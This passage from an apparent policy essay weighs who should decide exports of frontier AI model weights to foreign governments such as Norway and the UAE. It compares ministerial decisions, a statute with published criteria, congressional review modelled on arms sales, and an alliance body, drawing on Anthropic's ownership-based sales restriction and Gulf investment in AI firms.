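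Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an executive's estimate that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". OpenAI had already blocked use from inside China in 2024, so Anthropic's rule was new in restricting companies by ownership. The rule also protected Anthropic commercially by shutting out firms that might copy its models. However, in February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers.

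A company has weaker reasons to refuse a wealthy ally. Two days before Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it announced a funding round whose investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The Emirati investment firm MGX bought shares in OpenAI the following month, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. A developer deciding whether to sell weights to a Gulf state might therefore be judging the government of one of its own shareholders, though these investments do not show that either company would make such a sale.

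### Who should decide?

A minister can act fastest, as Lutnick's June letter showed. But National Law Review points out that the episode never appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. Hoefer warns that such decisions can add up to a policy before anyone has debated it. Under this system, Norway could not know in advance what would count against it, and the UAE could hope for a private deal.

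A statute with published criteria would give Norway and the UAE clearer answers. It could require independent courts, legislative oversight of military and intelligence use, secure storage and a record of keeping earlier promises. Norway would probably qualify and the UAE would not, but each could see why. Criteria can have perverse effects, as in 1958, when Congress rewarded Britain for having already built its own bomb. A country should therefore not qualify for a model's weights by showing that it can train a rival model. The statute would also need to let officials act on a newly discovered danger, for a limited time and with a duty to give reasons.

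Legislators could instead review each sale, as they do for weapons. The president must notify Congress of large arms sales 15 days in advance for NATO members and a few other close allies, and 30 days in advance for most others, including the Gulf states. Congress has never stopped a sale through a resolution of disapproval. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. A 30-day wait is also long for a model that a competitor may overtake within months. A stronger rule, requiring Congress to approve any transfer of a frontier model's weights to a foreign government, might still be workable because no developer needs to sell weights often.

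An alliance body would help Norway most, because Washington could not cut Norway off alone. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) would have a small group of European countries share the costs and main decisions of frontier AI development, with guaranteed access for members. Washington has little reason to submit its own models to such a body unless the members contribute something it lacks. The body would also be slow, since CoCom, its nearest precedent, needed unanimous agreement. The UAE would presumably stay outside, although a UAE official has asked for partners to be included in American decisions about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).
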